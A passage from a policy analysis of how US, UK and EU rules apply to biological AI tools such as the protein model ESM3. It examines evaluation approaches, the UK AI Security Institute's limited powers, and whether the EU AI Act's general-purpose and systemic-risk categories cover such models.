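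This later version is better, mainly because it relies less on compute. It would cover a small model trained on dangerous data, or one that its developers described as having a dangerous ability. But relying on developers' descriptions gives them a reason to understate what their models can do.

#### The cost to open science

Reviewing models before release would slow biologists' usual practice of sharing them openly. Bloomfield and colleagues reply that only a few models would need a review, so most laboratories would never deal with the agency. They add that the agency should have enough money to work quickly and that officials should start with a presumption in favour of openness.

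That addresses the concern about the field as a whole, but not about the few laboratories affected. If officials restrict a model to the developer's servers, other scientists cannot inspect it fully or adapt it to their own problems. The restriction would apply to some of the most advanced models, which they are especially likely to want to study.

Open weights also make evaluation harder. The developers of Evo, a DNA model, left certain viral genomes out of its training data as a precaution and then published the weights. Within weeks, other scientists had trained it further on data from a harmless family of viruses that infect humans. Evaluators therefore have to consider what people might do with a model after its release. A model that looks safe when tested may later become unsafe, and nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded.

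A US law might also drive research abroad. In a sample of 59 publications about biological models, 58% had at least one author in the US, as did 18 of the 20 models that took the most compute. An American rule would therefore have reached most of the largest models in that sample, at least at first. The researchers who studied the sample wanted countries to agree on common standards so that developers could not choose the most lenient country, but they thought leading countries should put good evaluations ahead of uniformity.

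#### Testing without making anything dangerous

Halstead objected that red-teaming biological tools might mean making a dangerous design in order to check it. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that physical tests could be risky and suggest harmless substitutes. For example, evaluators could test whether an AI-controlled robot can make a harmless virus without human help. They would decide in advance what result would be worrying, perhaps the robot completing a certain share of the steps by itself.

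This seems reasonable for laboratory robots, but it is less useful for a tool that designs proteins, where the concern is whether the design would work. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security offers a better approach for those tools, which is to compare a model's predictions with existing measurements of how changes to proteins affect their function. An evaluator can do this without making anything new.

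ESM3's developers had done something like this, comparing a version trained without data on potentially worrying viral proteins with one trained with it. Leaving out the data made the model worse at predictions about viral proteins without unduly harming its performance on other proteins. The comparison shows that such a test can measure whether a precaution works, but it does not show whether either version could design something dangerous, because predicting the effects of known changes is different from inventing a new design that works.

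The centre also recommended "review-based" assessments, which examine information about a model without testing its outputs. An assessor might use the model's purpose, its training data and its developers' claims to decide whether it needs further testing. This approach is safe and takes few resources. Halstead similarly recommended that governments review the published literature.

The centre acknowledged that very few public methods existed for evaluating the risks of biological models, and that building automated tests for so many kinds of model was still difficult. These problems affect government agencies as much as developers acting voluntarily. A law passed in 2024 could have required a documented risk assessment for some models straight away, but regulators would have had no test that reliably separated safe models from dangerous ones.

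### What had changed by December 2026

In May 2025, the month when the 2024 research policy took effect, President Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace it. The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026 and released on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means making a biological agent more dangerous in ways that could seriously harm society. The new policy is much stricter than the old one about laboratory work, but not about models:

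| | May 2024 policy | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| The riskiest laboratory work | Eligible for federal funding after review | Not eligible for federal funding |
| Building a biological tool | Outside the policy, with voluntary risk assessment encouraged | Not prohibited unless an "entity of concern" is involved |
| Making an agent that a tool designed | Covered if the laboratory work met the policy's criteria | Covered if the work meets, or might meet, the gain-of-function definition |
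| Institutions without federal funding | Strongly encouraged to adopt similar oversight | Strongly encouraged, with a warning that failure may affect future funding |
| Main penalty | Loss of current and future funding | Loss of current funding and up to five years' ineligibility |

Research that the policy does not prohibit can still be subject to some of its requirements. Institutions with federal life sciences funding must check all their life sciences research, which under the policy includes bioinformatics, against the policy's definitions. A scientist who applies for a grant to build a protein model may therefore have to confirm in writing that the project is not gain-of-function research. But the definition covers research "with a biological agent", so the scientist does not have to assess what other people could do with the model. Funding agencies had until January 2027 to finish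 their guidance on how the policy works in practice, which may clarify these requirements.

The exception for entities of concern covers research in countries that the government considers a threat, and research outside the US by institutions or people on government lists. Because the exception depends on who does the research and where, it could cut federal funding for a harmless model with a foreign partner but not for a more dangerous one built entirely by Americans.

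The new policy also drops the May 2024 request that developers of risky computational models assess them voluntarily, so developers of biological tools faced fewer requests under US research policy in late 2026 than in May 2024. OSTP will instead set up an interagency group to monitor developments in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes the group as an oversight body that will review the technology's use and development, but the policy's text gives it only the task of monitoring.

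According to a footnote in the policy, the government would need a new statute to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research in the US, including privately funded work. Regulating biological tools through grant conditions would have the same problem, because a company that does not want federal money can ignore the conditions.

Two federal actions in June 2026 did concern the release of AI models. President Trump's order on voluntary review called for a framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October 2026, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, even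 though the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

Neither action appears to have applied to specialised biological tools. The framework is voluntary and covers leading general-purpose models, and Burg and Worcester's account of the order describes a review of cyber capabilities. The action against Anthropic applied to one company's general-purpose models. It shows that the government will sometimes use export law to stop a release, which it might one day try with a biological tool. But officials use this power case by case, so developers cannot tell from it in advance what to assess or when to hold a model back. The power is also of little use once a developer has published a model's weights.

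In its briefing of 16 November 2026, the Congressional Research Service found that no federal law gave any agency broad authority over AI in general or over its use in biology. The White House policy of that month on screening DNA orders places duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of biological tools.

The briefing describes three relevant Senate bills:

- S. 4069 would have NIST set definitions and standards to make biological datasets ready for use in AI models.
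- S. 3952 would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools for AI, and includes measures against its unintended use to develop chemical or biological threats.
- S. 4363 would have the next national biodefence assessment consider the risks of engineering biology and how to modernise the relevant laws.

S. 3952 is the most relevant of the three bills, because a mandatory system would first need better evaluation tools. As the briefing describes them, though, none of the three would require a developer to assess a biological tool or limit its release. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will lapse unless a member reintroduces it.

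## The United Kingdom's testing institute and the lack of legal duties

The UK had no dedicated AI statute in 2024 and still has none. The government asked existing regulators to apply general principles to AI in their own fields and set up a state institute to study the most powerful models by agreement with their developers. Neither arrangement required anyone to assess a biological tool, report it or delay its release.

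### General principles for existing regulators

The UK Government set out this policy on 6 February 2024 in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its response to a public consultation. The policy's five principles cover safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge decisions. Regulators in fields such as medicines, competition and data protection were to interpret the principles for themselves, but no law obliged them to do so. The government reasoned that the risk from AI depends mostly on how people use it, so it is usually better to regulate uses than the technology itself.

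Relying on existing regulators makes sense for software that helps a doctor reach a diagnosis, because a regulator already oversees medical devices. It does much less to prevent misuse of a biological tool, because someone who wants to make a pathogen will not seek a regulator's approval.

The government defined a category of "highly capable narrow AI", meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced ones on a small set of tasks, and gave biology as an example. It also warned that someone could use a drug-discovery model to create harmful compounds. But when it discussed possible future duties, it focused on general-purpose models, partly because it thought an existing regulator was more likely to be able to deal with a narrow system. It did not name a regulator for protein-design models, and there is no obvious candidate. It accepted that narrow systems with dangerous capabilities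 might need different measures, and promised to keep gathering evidence.

Ministers expected every country to need AI legislation eventually, but they would introduce it only if two conditions were met. They had to doubt that all the relevant parties would follow voluntary measures effectively, and they had to be confident that a targeted measure would reduce the risk without unduly holding back innovation. The first condition was easy to meet because so many laboratories were building biological tools. The second was the main obstacle because the UK, like the US, lacked a reliable test for dangerous tools.

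The other main policy was the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy*, published in June 2023, which aims to make the country resilient to biological threats by 2030. Its headline commitments include a real-time system for monitoring threats, a dedicated minister who reports to Parliament, and regular emergency exercises. These are tasks for the government and place no duties on developers. Manlangit and colleagues found four UK policies relevant to protein-design models: this strategy, its 2025 progress report, the National AI Strategy and a voluntary code on the cyber security of AI. None gave officials an enforceable way to intervene before someone tried to physically make a design.

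### What the institute can and cannot compel

The UK government launched the AI Safety Institute around the time of the international AI safety summit it hosted in November 2023, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute tests advanced models, researches safety and shares information with companies and other governments.

In its February 2024 response, the UK Government stated that the institute "is not a regulator". The institute cannot make a developer hand over a model, disclose test results or postpone a release. It relies on promises from leading companies for access to unreleased models, and it exchanges information voluntarily. If it finds a dangerous capability, it can discuss safeguards with the developer and work with the rest of government. It does not certify models as safe, because the government doubted that the available tests could justify doing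 so.

Voluntary cooperation has worked reasonably well with large companies. Before the 2023 summit, the technology secretary asked seven of them to publish their safety policies, and all seven did. But a company that cooperates can still decide how much to reveal. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) is a transcript of questions that Byrne, an MP, put to the prime minister. He complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A developer of biological tools would be equally free to withhold information, though this dispute was not about biology.

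Access is less of a problem for most biological tools, because their weights are open and the institute's remit includes open models. But the institute can download such a model only when everyone else can. For these tools, the most important powers it lacks are the power to learn about a model in advance and the power to delay its release.

### What the institute has published on biology

Most of the institute's work has been on general-purpose models. Halstead noted that by August 2024 the institute had reported little about its work on biological tools.

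The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025), the first progress report on the biosecurity strategy, came out in July 2025. By then the government had a "standing capability" to evaluate how advanced AI could assist chemical and biological misuse. It had also worked with companies to address risks and help them develop their own thresholds. The testing capability is an achievement, since few governments had one in 2023. However, "advanced AI" could mean chatbots, biological tools or both, and the companies were still choosing their own thresholds.

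The UK Government published the second progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), on 14 July 2026. Its section on responsible innovation lists the institute's *Frontier Trends Report* of December 2025 among publications covering AI and biology. A second edition of the *Frontier Trends Report* is due to assess what frontier models can do in biology. "Frontier" usually refers to the most capable general-purpose models, so these reports may reveal little about a small protein model from a university.

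The institute's 2026 work on filtering the training data of open-weight biological models is more directly relevant. The developers of ESM3 and Evo also filtered their training data. This safeguard suits open models because its effects are built into the model, unlike those of a filter on a company's server, although further training may weaken them. The institute can study and recommend data filtering but cannot require developers to use it.

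### The proposal for regular risk assessment

The most detailed British proposal for biological tools came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks. Nelson and Rose's *Report launch* described the centre's earlier work on sorting the tools by what they can do, how mature those abilities are and which uses carry a high risk of misuse. It also examined how AI could affect each step of developing a biological weapon, from intention to release. The aim was to find the few abilities worth watching, so that governments would not have to treat every protein model as a threat.

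In 2024 Smith, Rose and colleagues turned this approach into three recommendations in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*: a regular risk assessment of the whole range of biological tools, based on published literature and expert advice; research into technical safeguards; and voluntary guidelines for developers.

Smith and colleagues did not think evaluations, the usual method for chatbots, were yet practical for biological tools. Halstead, who supported the same idea, explained how a review could work instead. Officials would first list potentially dangerous capabilities and estimate how much risk each would create. They would then search papers from universities and companies for signs that released models had those capabilities. If they found something worrying, they could commission closer study, fund safeguards, issue guidance or propose new rules.

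This kind of review is safer than red-teaming because reviewers use only published findings. It is also cheap, and a government can review hundreds of tools this way without asking each developer for access, which suits a field with many small laboratories.

A literature review has two weaknesses as a way to assess models. It can identify a dangerous ability only after a paper has reported it, and by then the model's weights may already be public. It also misses dangerous abilities that developers do not look for, and a company may publish nothing at all. A literature review is therefore a good way to decide what to study next, but a poor basis for declaring a particular model safe.

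The government has acted on parts of this programme, though not necessarily because of the proposal:

| Recommendation | Government action by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular risk assessment of biological tools | A standing capability to evaluate misuse of advanced AI, but no published series of reviews covering biological tools |
| Research into safeguards | Research by the AI Security Institute on filtering training data |
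| Voluntary guidelines for developers | No guidelines for biological tools among the achievements in either progress report, although the national research funder updated its statement on research that others might misuse |

The first row is the hardest to judge because the government may have carried out reviews and kept them secret, as Halstead advised. Outside government, the centre has worked with RAND on a risk index for biological tools. The funder's statement sets expectations for the people and organisations that UK Research and Innovation funds, so it does not cover a company that relies on private investors.

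The government also set up a Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel in 2023, with members from industry, universities and think tanks. The panel helped officials choose their priorities, including the combination of engineering biology with AI. It gives scientists a regular way to advise ministers, but it does not review individual models.

### Expertise before rules

Smith and colleagues supported the government's decision not to regulate biological tools immediately. They thought too little was known about either the risks or the possible safeguards to decide which tools a law should cover. A badly drafted law might burden hundreds of harmless projects and still miss the few dangerous ones. An institute can hire specialists and change its methods without waiting for Parliament.

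Uncertainty about the risk strengthens this case. Sundaram, a Cambridge researcher, emphasises that weapons developers have to test their designs repeatedly in the physical world, where practical skill still matters. She cites a March 2025 report by the US National Academies, which found that existing tools could help design molecules such as toxins but not modify or create pathogens as an attacker would want. The second finding soon became outdated, as by August 2026 Pappas was reporting on scientists who use AI to design new viruses. Sundaram's point about laboratory work has held up better, although automation may gradually weaken it.

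Biological AI tools also have substantial benefits. According to the UK Government, in the year to July 2026 a Cambridge team developed the first vaccine designed entirely by AI. The country's public health agency uses biological tools to study drug resistance in tuberculosis and to predict which strains of bird flu might spread to people. A rule that slowed such work would harm public health as well as reduce commercial opportunities.

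A purely British rule would also have limited reach. Of the 103 protein-engineering models that Manlangit and colleagues could assign to a country, 11 came from UK institutions and 42 from American ones. A duty on British developers alone would therefore probably cover only about a tenth of such models, though this estimate is rough because the sample leaves out some influential models, including ESM3. The government said in 2024 that it would consider whether any future duties for developers of general-purpose models should apply abroad.

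The main argument against the approach is that voluntary cooperation works poorly when there are many developers, as there already were for biological tools in 2024. A university group may have no staff to negotiate with the institute and no reason to contact it. The UK Government recognised the general problem that year, when it wrote that voluntary approaches would become much harder to govern if more firms built highly capable systems.

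On balance, the government was right in 2024 not to require tests that nobody knew how to run. Its case against a simple reporting requirement was weaker. It said its first challenge was a lack of knowledge about what the most powerful systems could do, and reports from developers would have helped with that, especially for models that companies keep private. The requirement could have covered only tools with certain abilities or sensitive training data, which would have exempted most laboratories. It could have given the institute a chance to talk to a developer before a dangerous release, though it would not have stopped the release by itself.

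### Export controls

It is less clear whether UK export controls apply to the weights of biological models. The biosecurity strategy's two progress reports and Manlangit and colleagues' review mention no explicit control on them. This is only weak evidence that the weights are uncontrolled, because none of these documents fully surveys export law, and a general control on software or technical information might cover some models.

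The UK coordinates these controls with other countries through the Australia Group. In the year to July 2026, it presented papers to the group on AI risks, to help members understand how new technologies affect their controls. Members were evidently still working out how AI fits into a system built mainly around physical goods. The UK also plans to seek further controls on toxins, equipment and technologies.

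### The debate over an AI bill

Pressure for a general AI law grew during 2026. In February, *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now* (Holmes, 2026) argued that existing regulators lacked the capacity, expertise and enforcement tools to control AI. Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, wanted a bill to replace what he called a piecemeal approach.

In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, also called for new legislation and a single AI regulator with enforcement powers (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 recommendations, including a duty of due diligence for developers and organisations that use AI. Such a duty might cover biological tools if Parliament drafted it broadly. But the committee's main concerns were discrimination,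 privacy and people's ability to seek redress, so a bill based on its report would not necessarily deal with biological weapons.

The government was reluctant to commit itself. *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported that it had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for mandatory measures before AI models are released. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Replying to the committee on 20 November, the government stressed the role of existing specialist regulators.

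Ten days later Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to conclude during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use that keeps AI away from bad actors. So far, Burnham has only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations. When asked about a dedicated AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has set no timetable for a bill.

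A narrower law on biological risks is also possible. In its July 2026 progress report, the UK Government admitted that technology was advancing faster than policy and leaving gaps in oversight. It planned to "scope options to legislate" on biosecurity when parliamentary time allowed, including on the misuse of AI-enabled biological capabilities. This goes further than the 2025 report, in which the government promised only "proportionate policy solutions" to the risks of combining engineering biology with new technologies. But scoping options is only an early step towards a bill, and the plan was made under Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that two days after the report was published, a minister answering a question in the Lords about AI legislation pointed instead to a bill on regulation for growth and to the AI Security Institute's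 work.

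## The EU AI Act and whether it covers biological tools

Unlike the UK, the EU had a binding AI statute in 2024. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Some duties apply to AI systems, which are products people can use, and others apply to general-purpose AI models, which are the trained networks companies build such products around.

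The Act could require the developer of a biological tool to assess its risks if the tool counts as either a high-risk system or a general-purpose model with systemic risk. This obligation does not apply if the tool falls under one of the Act's research exclusions. EvolutionaryScale's protein model ESM3 is a good test case because it is one of the largest and most versatile biological tools, and lawyers and policy researchers have already debated its status under the Act.

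### The research exclusions

Article 2 of the EU AI Act contains two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", even after release. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any model, but only until the model reaches the market. Halstead cites Article 2(8) for the sole-purpose exclusion, which is in Article 2(6).

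He doubted that this exclusion would exempt biological tools, because most are open to download and nobody can tell whether all the users are scientists. But the exclusion depends on why a developer made and supplied the tool, so a stranger's later misuse would not obviously end it. The word "sole" is a bigger obstacle to exemption. One of the EU AI Act's recitals, which guide interpretation but create no duties, confirms that AI systems not made solely for research remain covered even if people use them for it. A company that sells a protein model to drug makers is therefore not exempt just because its customers are scientists.

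Universities may have another way to avoid the rules on general-purpose models, which apply to anyone who places one on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Act's definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the model to be supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". A free download can count as commercial, but an academic group that posts a model's weights alongside a journal article can argue that its activity is not.

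The Act can cover models that a company keeps private. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a private model counts as being on the market if the company uses it for processes essential to a product or service it provides to others. This might apply to a drug company that designs medicines with its own unreleased model, if the model is general-purpose.

*Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) argues that the research exclusions do not cover the largest version of ESM3. This seems right, because a company developed it and offers commercial licences for the ESM3 family. The small downloadable version, which is free for academic research, has a better claim to an exclusion. Models from Biohub, a non-profit, may have a still stronger claim because its activity is less clearly commercial.

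### The high-risk category

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its intended use. The first group includes safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. For the second, *Annex III* lists sensitive areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement.

Halstead gave two reasons why a biological tool was unlikely to qualify as high-risk. Annex III depends on the provider's intended use of a system, and developers do not intend their tools for biological weapons. The annex also has no entry for biological weapons. Both reasons still hold. The Act separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but such misuse does not by itself make a system high-risk.

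In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidance on the high-risk category, which Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarises. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. That makes it harder to avoid the rules with vague marketing. It does not bring weapon-making under the high-risk rules, because the Commission can treat only listed uses as intended, and making a weapon is not one of them.

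The Commission cannot add a new area of risk to Annex III by itself. It can propose one each year, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, would have to approve it. Halstead was therefore right that this route requires new legislation.

Some biological tools may still be high-risk for other reasons. For example, a genome model could qualify if it is part of a medical device that interprets patients' mutations. Its provider would then have to show that it is safe for patients, which is separate from whether someone could use it to design a pathogen.

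### What counts as general-purpose

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model must display "significant generality" and be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". It must also be possible to integrate the model into a variety of other systems. The Act defines neither quoted phrase.

ESM3 clearly meets the last condition because, as Qureshi and colleagues point out, other software can use its output to rank or screen proteins. The other two conditions are harder to judge. ESM3 can generate new protein sequences, predict a protein's structure or function, and find a sequence that would fold into a given structure. A biochemist would call these distinct tasks, but someone comparing ESM3 with a chatbot that writes software, translates novels and explains tax law might call them variations on one task.

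The recitals leave it unclear whether a biological model such as ESM3 counts as a general-purpose AI model. A consultation paper from the European Commission (2025) quotes recital 97, which bases the definition on a model's "key functional characteristics", meaning generality and competence at many tasks. That largely repeats Article 3(63). Under recital 98, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and its developers trained it on a large amount of data by self-supervision, in which it learns to predict hidden parts of the data. Every version of ESM3 has more than a billion parameters and learned this way. But recital 99 gives large generative models as the typical example, and mentions text, audio, images and video.

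The text of the Act leaves ESM3's status open. Recital 98 is the best support for including ESM3, but it would also include a large model that can only forecast the weather. The recital makes more sense as a rule of thumb that its drafters wrote with language models in mind. Recital 99 is not decisive either, because it gives a typical example, which does not exclude others.

### Systemic risk

The developer of a general-purpose model has to assess dangers such as biological misuse only if the model has systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a page in its online edition of the Act, lists two ways a model can qualify. It can have "high impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either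 on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

The largest version of ESM3 was trained with about a ninth of the computing needed to reach the Act's threshold. The Act also counts some computing outside the main training run, such as generating private synthetic data. ESM3 would reach the threshold only if this extra computing were more than eight times the published training compute, which is implausible.

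The remaining route is designation, for which Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists seven criteria, including a model's size, training data, benchmark performance and number of users. One criterion concerns a model's inputs and outputs, with "biological sequences" as an example. Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, so a model does not need to meet all of them.

Qureshi and colleagues infer that legislators had biological risks in mind. This inference is reasonable, but the annex applies only to models that are already general-purpose, so the legislators may have been thinking of a chatbot that can also read and write DNA sequences.

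The same criterion refers to the state of the art "for each modality", meaning each type of input or output. This suggests that the Commission could compare a protein model with other protein models instead of the best chatbots. On that comparison, ESM3 was among the most advanced models when it came out in 2024. This is a better argument for designation than the mention of biological sequences, although ESM3 would first have to count as general-purpose.

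The Act's definition of systemic risk fits biological tools quite well. It includes foreseeable harm to public health and security, and recital 110 mentions models that lower the barriers to developing weapons. However, a biological tool could create this kind of harm without being a type of model that the rules cover.

### Duties, exemptions and fines

The duties for general-purpose models are mainly in Articles 53 and 55:

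| Classification | Provider's main duties | Effect of an open-source release |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | Keep technical documentation; inform companies that build on the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data | Only the copyright policy and the summary remain |
| General-purpose with systemic risk | All of the above; notify the Commission; test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft | No exemption |

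Only the second row includes a risk assessment. If the Commission decided that ESM3 was general-purpose but posed no systemic risk, the provider would have to produce more documentation but would not have to consider whether the model could help someone design a pathogen.

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must publish the weights and let anyone use, modify and share the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use. If ESM3 counted as general-purpose, its provider would therefore not be exempt if it released the model under a non-commercial licence. Developers can check users' identities and prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety without losing the exemption, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate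 unfairly.

The rules on fine-tuning are less well suited to biology. According to the Commission's FAQ, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning usually uses far less, so a team could turn an open language model into a specialised biological tool without taking on those duties.

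A provider may have to limit who can use its model to reduce risk as Article 55 requires, but the article does not prohibit the release of dangerous models. The Commission can demand information, evaluate the model, require safety measures and order a recall. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, which probably includes most start-ups that make biological tools.

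These powers are recent, and a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed other parts of the Act. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the amendment's entry into force to 27 July 2026. The main dates are now:

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, including fines |
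| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for systems with high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

ESM3 came out in 2024, so even if it counts as general-purpose, its provider probably has until August 2027 to comply. Newer models, such as the ones Biohub announced in May 2026, would not have this grace period.

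The Commission expects risk assessment for a model with systemic risk to begin at the start of the main training run and continue for as long as the model is in use. This matters for biological tools because assessing a tool after it is published is too late to prevent downloads. But the rules for this early period are vague. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the AI Office had promised to clarify how the duties apply during development, but the guidelines hardly explain it.

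### The July 2025 guidelines

The Commission published its guidelines on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so they are the starting point for a developer who wants to know whether the Commission will scrutinise a model.

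In its April 2025 consultation paper, the Commission had suggested a threshold of 10^22 FLOP for general-purpose models. People often call this the draft, but Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* describes it as a "Preliminary Approach", and there was no full draft. Under paragraph 17 of the final guidelines, a model is presumptively general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

- its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP;
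- it can generate language, as text or audio, or can turn text into images or video.

A footnote explains that the threshold rose because the Commission had based the lower figure partly on models that academic groups and non-profits trained purely for research, and it decided that these were not representative of the models the Act should cover. This was a sensible correction for language models, which are mostly built by companies. But universities and non-profits build many of the most important biological tools, so the same reasoning excludes much of that field.

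The new figure is the same as the 2023 US threshold for biological sequence models, but the Commission uses it to identify modest-sized language models. It reflects the compute that developers typically use to train a model with about a billion parameters on a large amount of data. One of the Commission's examples has 1.54 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. The downloadable version of ESM3 is nearly as large but was trained on only about 320 billion tokens. ESM3 therefore passes the parameter test in recital 98 but is far below the guidelines' compute threshold.

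The European Commission explains in paragraph 19 that it emphasizes language because models that generate it can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It writes, "No other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities." The Commission also includes models that turn text into images or video because they can produce a wide range of content.

Under paragraph 20, a model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The paragraph also allows a model that does not meet the criterion to qualify "exceptionally" if it displays significant generality and can do a wide range of distinct tasks.

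The guidelines' examples suggest that the Commission would not readily make an exception for a protein model. They exclude models that play chess, transcribe speech or simulate "weather patterns or physical systems", even if training takes 10^24 FLOP, about as much as the largest ESM3. The last example is the closest comparison, because a protein is a physical system. However, the Commission excludes such a model only if it can do a narrow set of tasks, so the example does not settle how to treat a model that can do many different things with proteins.

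### Biological risk in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI places much more emphasis on biological risk. Providers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that choose another method must explain why it is adequate, and the AI Office may ask them for more information.

Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories must assess and mitigate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others. According to Hopkins, the chapter covers both models that could make biological attacks more common and models that could make an attack more devastating. The concern about more devastating attacks applies particularly to biological tools.

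The code describes how providers should handle risk, and the guidelines help determine which providers have to. Hopkins sees a contradiction between them, because the guidelines seem to exclude the models most likely to make attacks worse. But the code would need a section on biological risk even if no protein model were covered, because chatbots can create that risk. It is still awkward that the most detailed European rules on biological risk from AI do not clearly apply to the AI models that biologists build.

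A provider whose general-purpose model has no systemic risk can still sign up to the code's systemic-risk commitments. EvolutionaryScale or Biohub could also follow the same procedures, but this would be voluntary, as in the UK.

### Four readings of the law

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the British think tank that proposed regular risk assessments, also examined the question, in a January 2025 report by Moulange, Nelson and Wünn. Its reading differs from those of Halstead, Hopkins, and Qureshi and colleagues:

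| Reading | Are biological tools covered? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Halstead, August 2024 | No, unless legislators amend the Act | They are in neither the high-risk nor the general-purpose category |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, January 2025 | The Act struggles to accommodate them | The framework suits models that specialise in one field poorly |
| Hopkins, November 2025 | Some could be, if the AI Office clarifies its guidance | Protein sequences are a language, or generality within biology is enough |
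| Qureshi and colleagues, 2026 | ESM3 is not meaningfully regulated | The Act is ambiguous and the guidelines resolve the ambiguity against it |

Halstead's conclusion is right for the high-risk category but too strong for general-purpose models. If the definition of a general-purpose model is unclear, as he accepts, the Commission can interpret it more broadly without new legislation. His most important point is that some dangerous biological tools do only one thing. No reasonable interpretation of "general-purpose" could include these tools.

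The centre's conclusion, as Qureshi and colleagues summarise it, is more cautious and has held up well. The Act's test is how broad a model's abilities are, and a specialised model can be dangerous without broad abilities. But the report came out six months before the guidelines, so it could not consider their language criterion.

#### Proteins as a language

Hopkins notes that the largest ESM3 exceeds 10^23 FLOP and compares its use of amino acids to a chatbot's use of words. The guidelines do not state that "language" must mean human language, and they mention "natural language" only in an example. A footnote provides some further support for a broader reading. In it, the Commission includes computer code in "text", so it evidently does not limit the term to languages that people speak.

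Even so, this reading is hard to reconcile with paragraph 19. The Commission singled out language because a model can use it to communicate and reason about almost anything. Including code fits that rationale because people use it to make computers do an enormous range of things. A protein sequence carries biological information, but nobody can use one to ask a question or explain an answer. The AI Office could adopt Hopkins's definition, but that would be more a change of policy than a clarification.

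#### Generality within biology

Hopkins's other argument is much stronger. It relies on paragraph 20, under which a model does not need to generate language. If a model can do many distinct biological tasks well, the Commission could treat it as one of the exceptions. Nothing in Article 3(63) requires a model's tasks to come from different fields.

The best evidence that ESM3 is general-purpose is the list of tasks it can do. Hopkins also argues that it communicates, stores knowledge and reasons in the language of proteins, but this relies on the same doubtful comparison with human language. Another suggestion is that even narrow biological models might qualify because one model's output can be another's input. That would stretch the definition too far, since the same is true of most software. The ability to link tools may be a good reason to assess them in combination, but it does not make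 each one general-purpose.

#### The case that ESM3 is unregulated

Qureshi and colleagues give the best account of how the Act applies in practice. The Act's text could cover ESM3, but the Commission's guidelines suggest that it doesn't, and a developer who follows the guidelines could reasonably conclude that the Act imposes no relevant duties.

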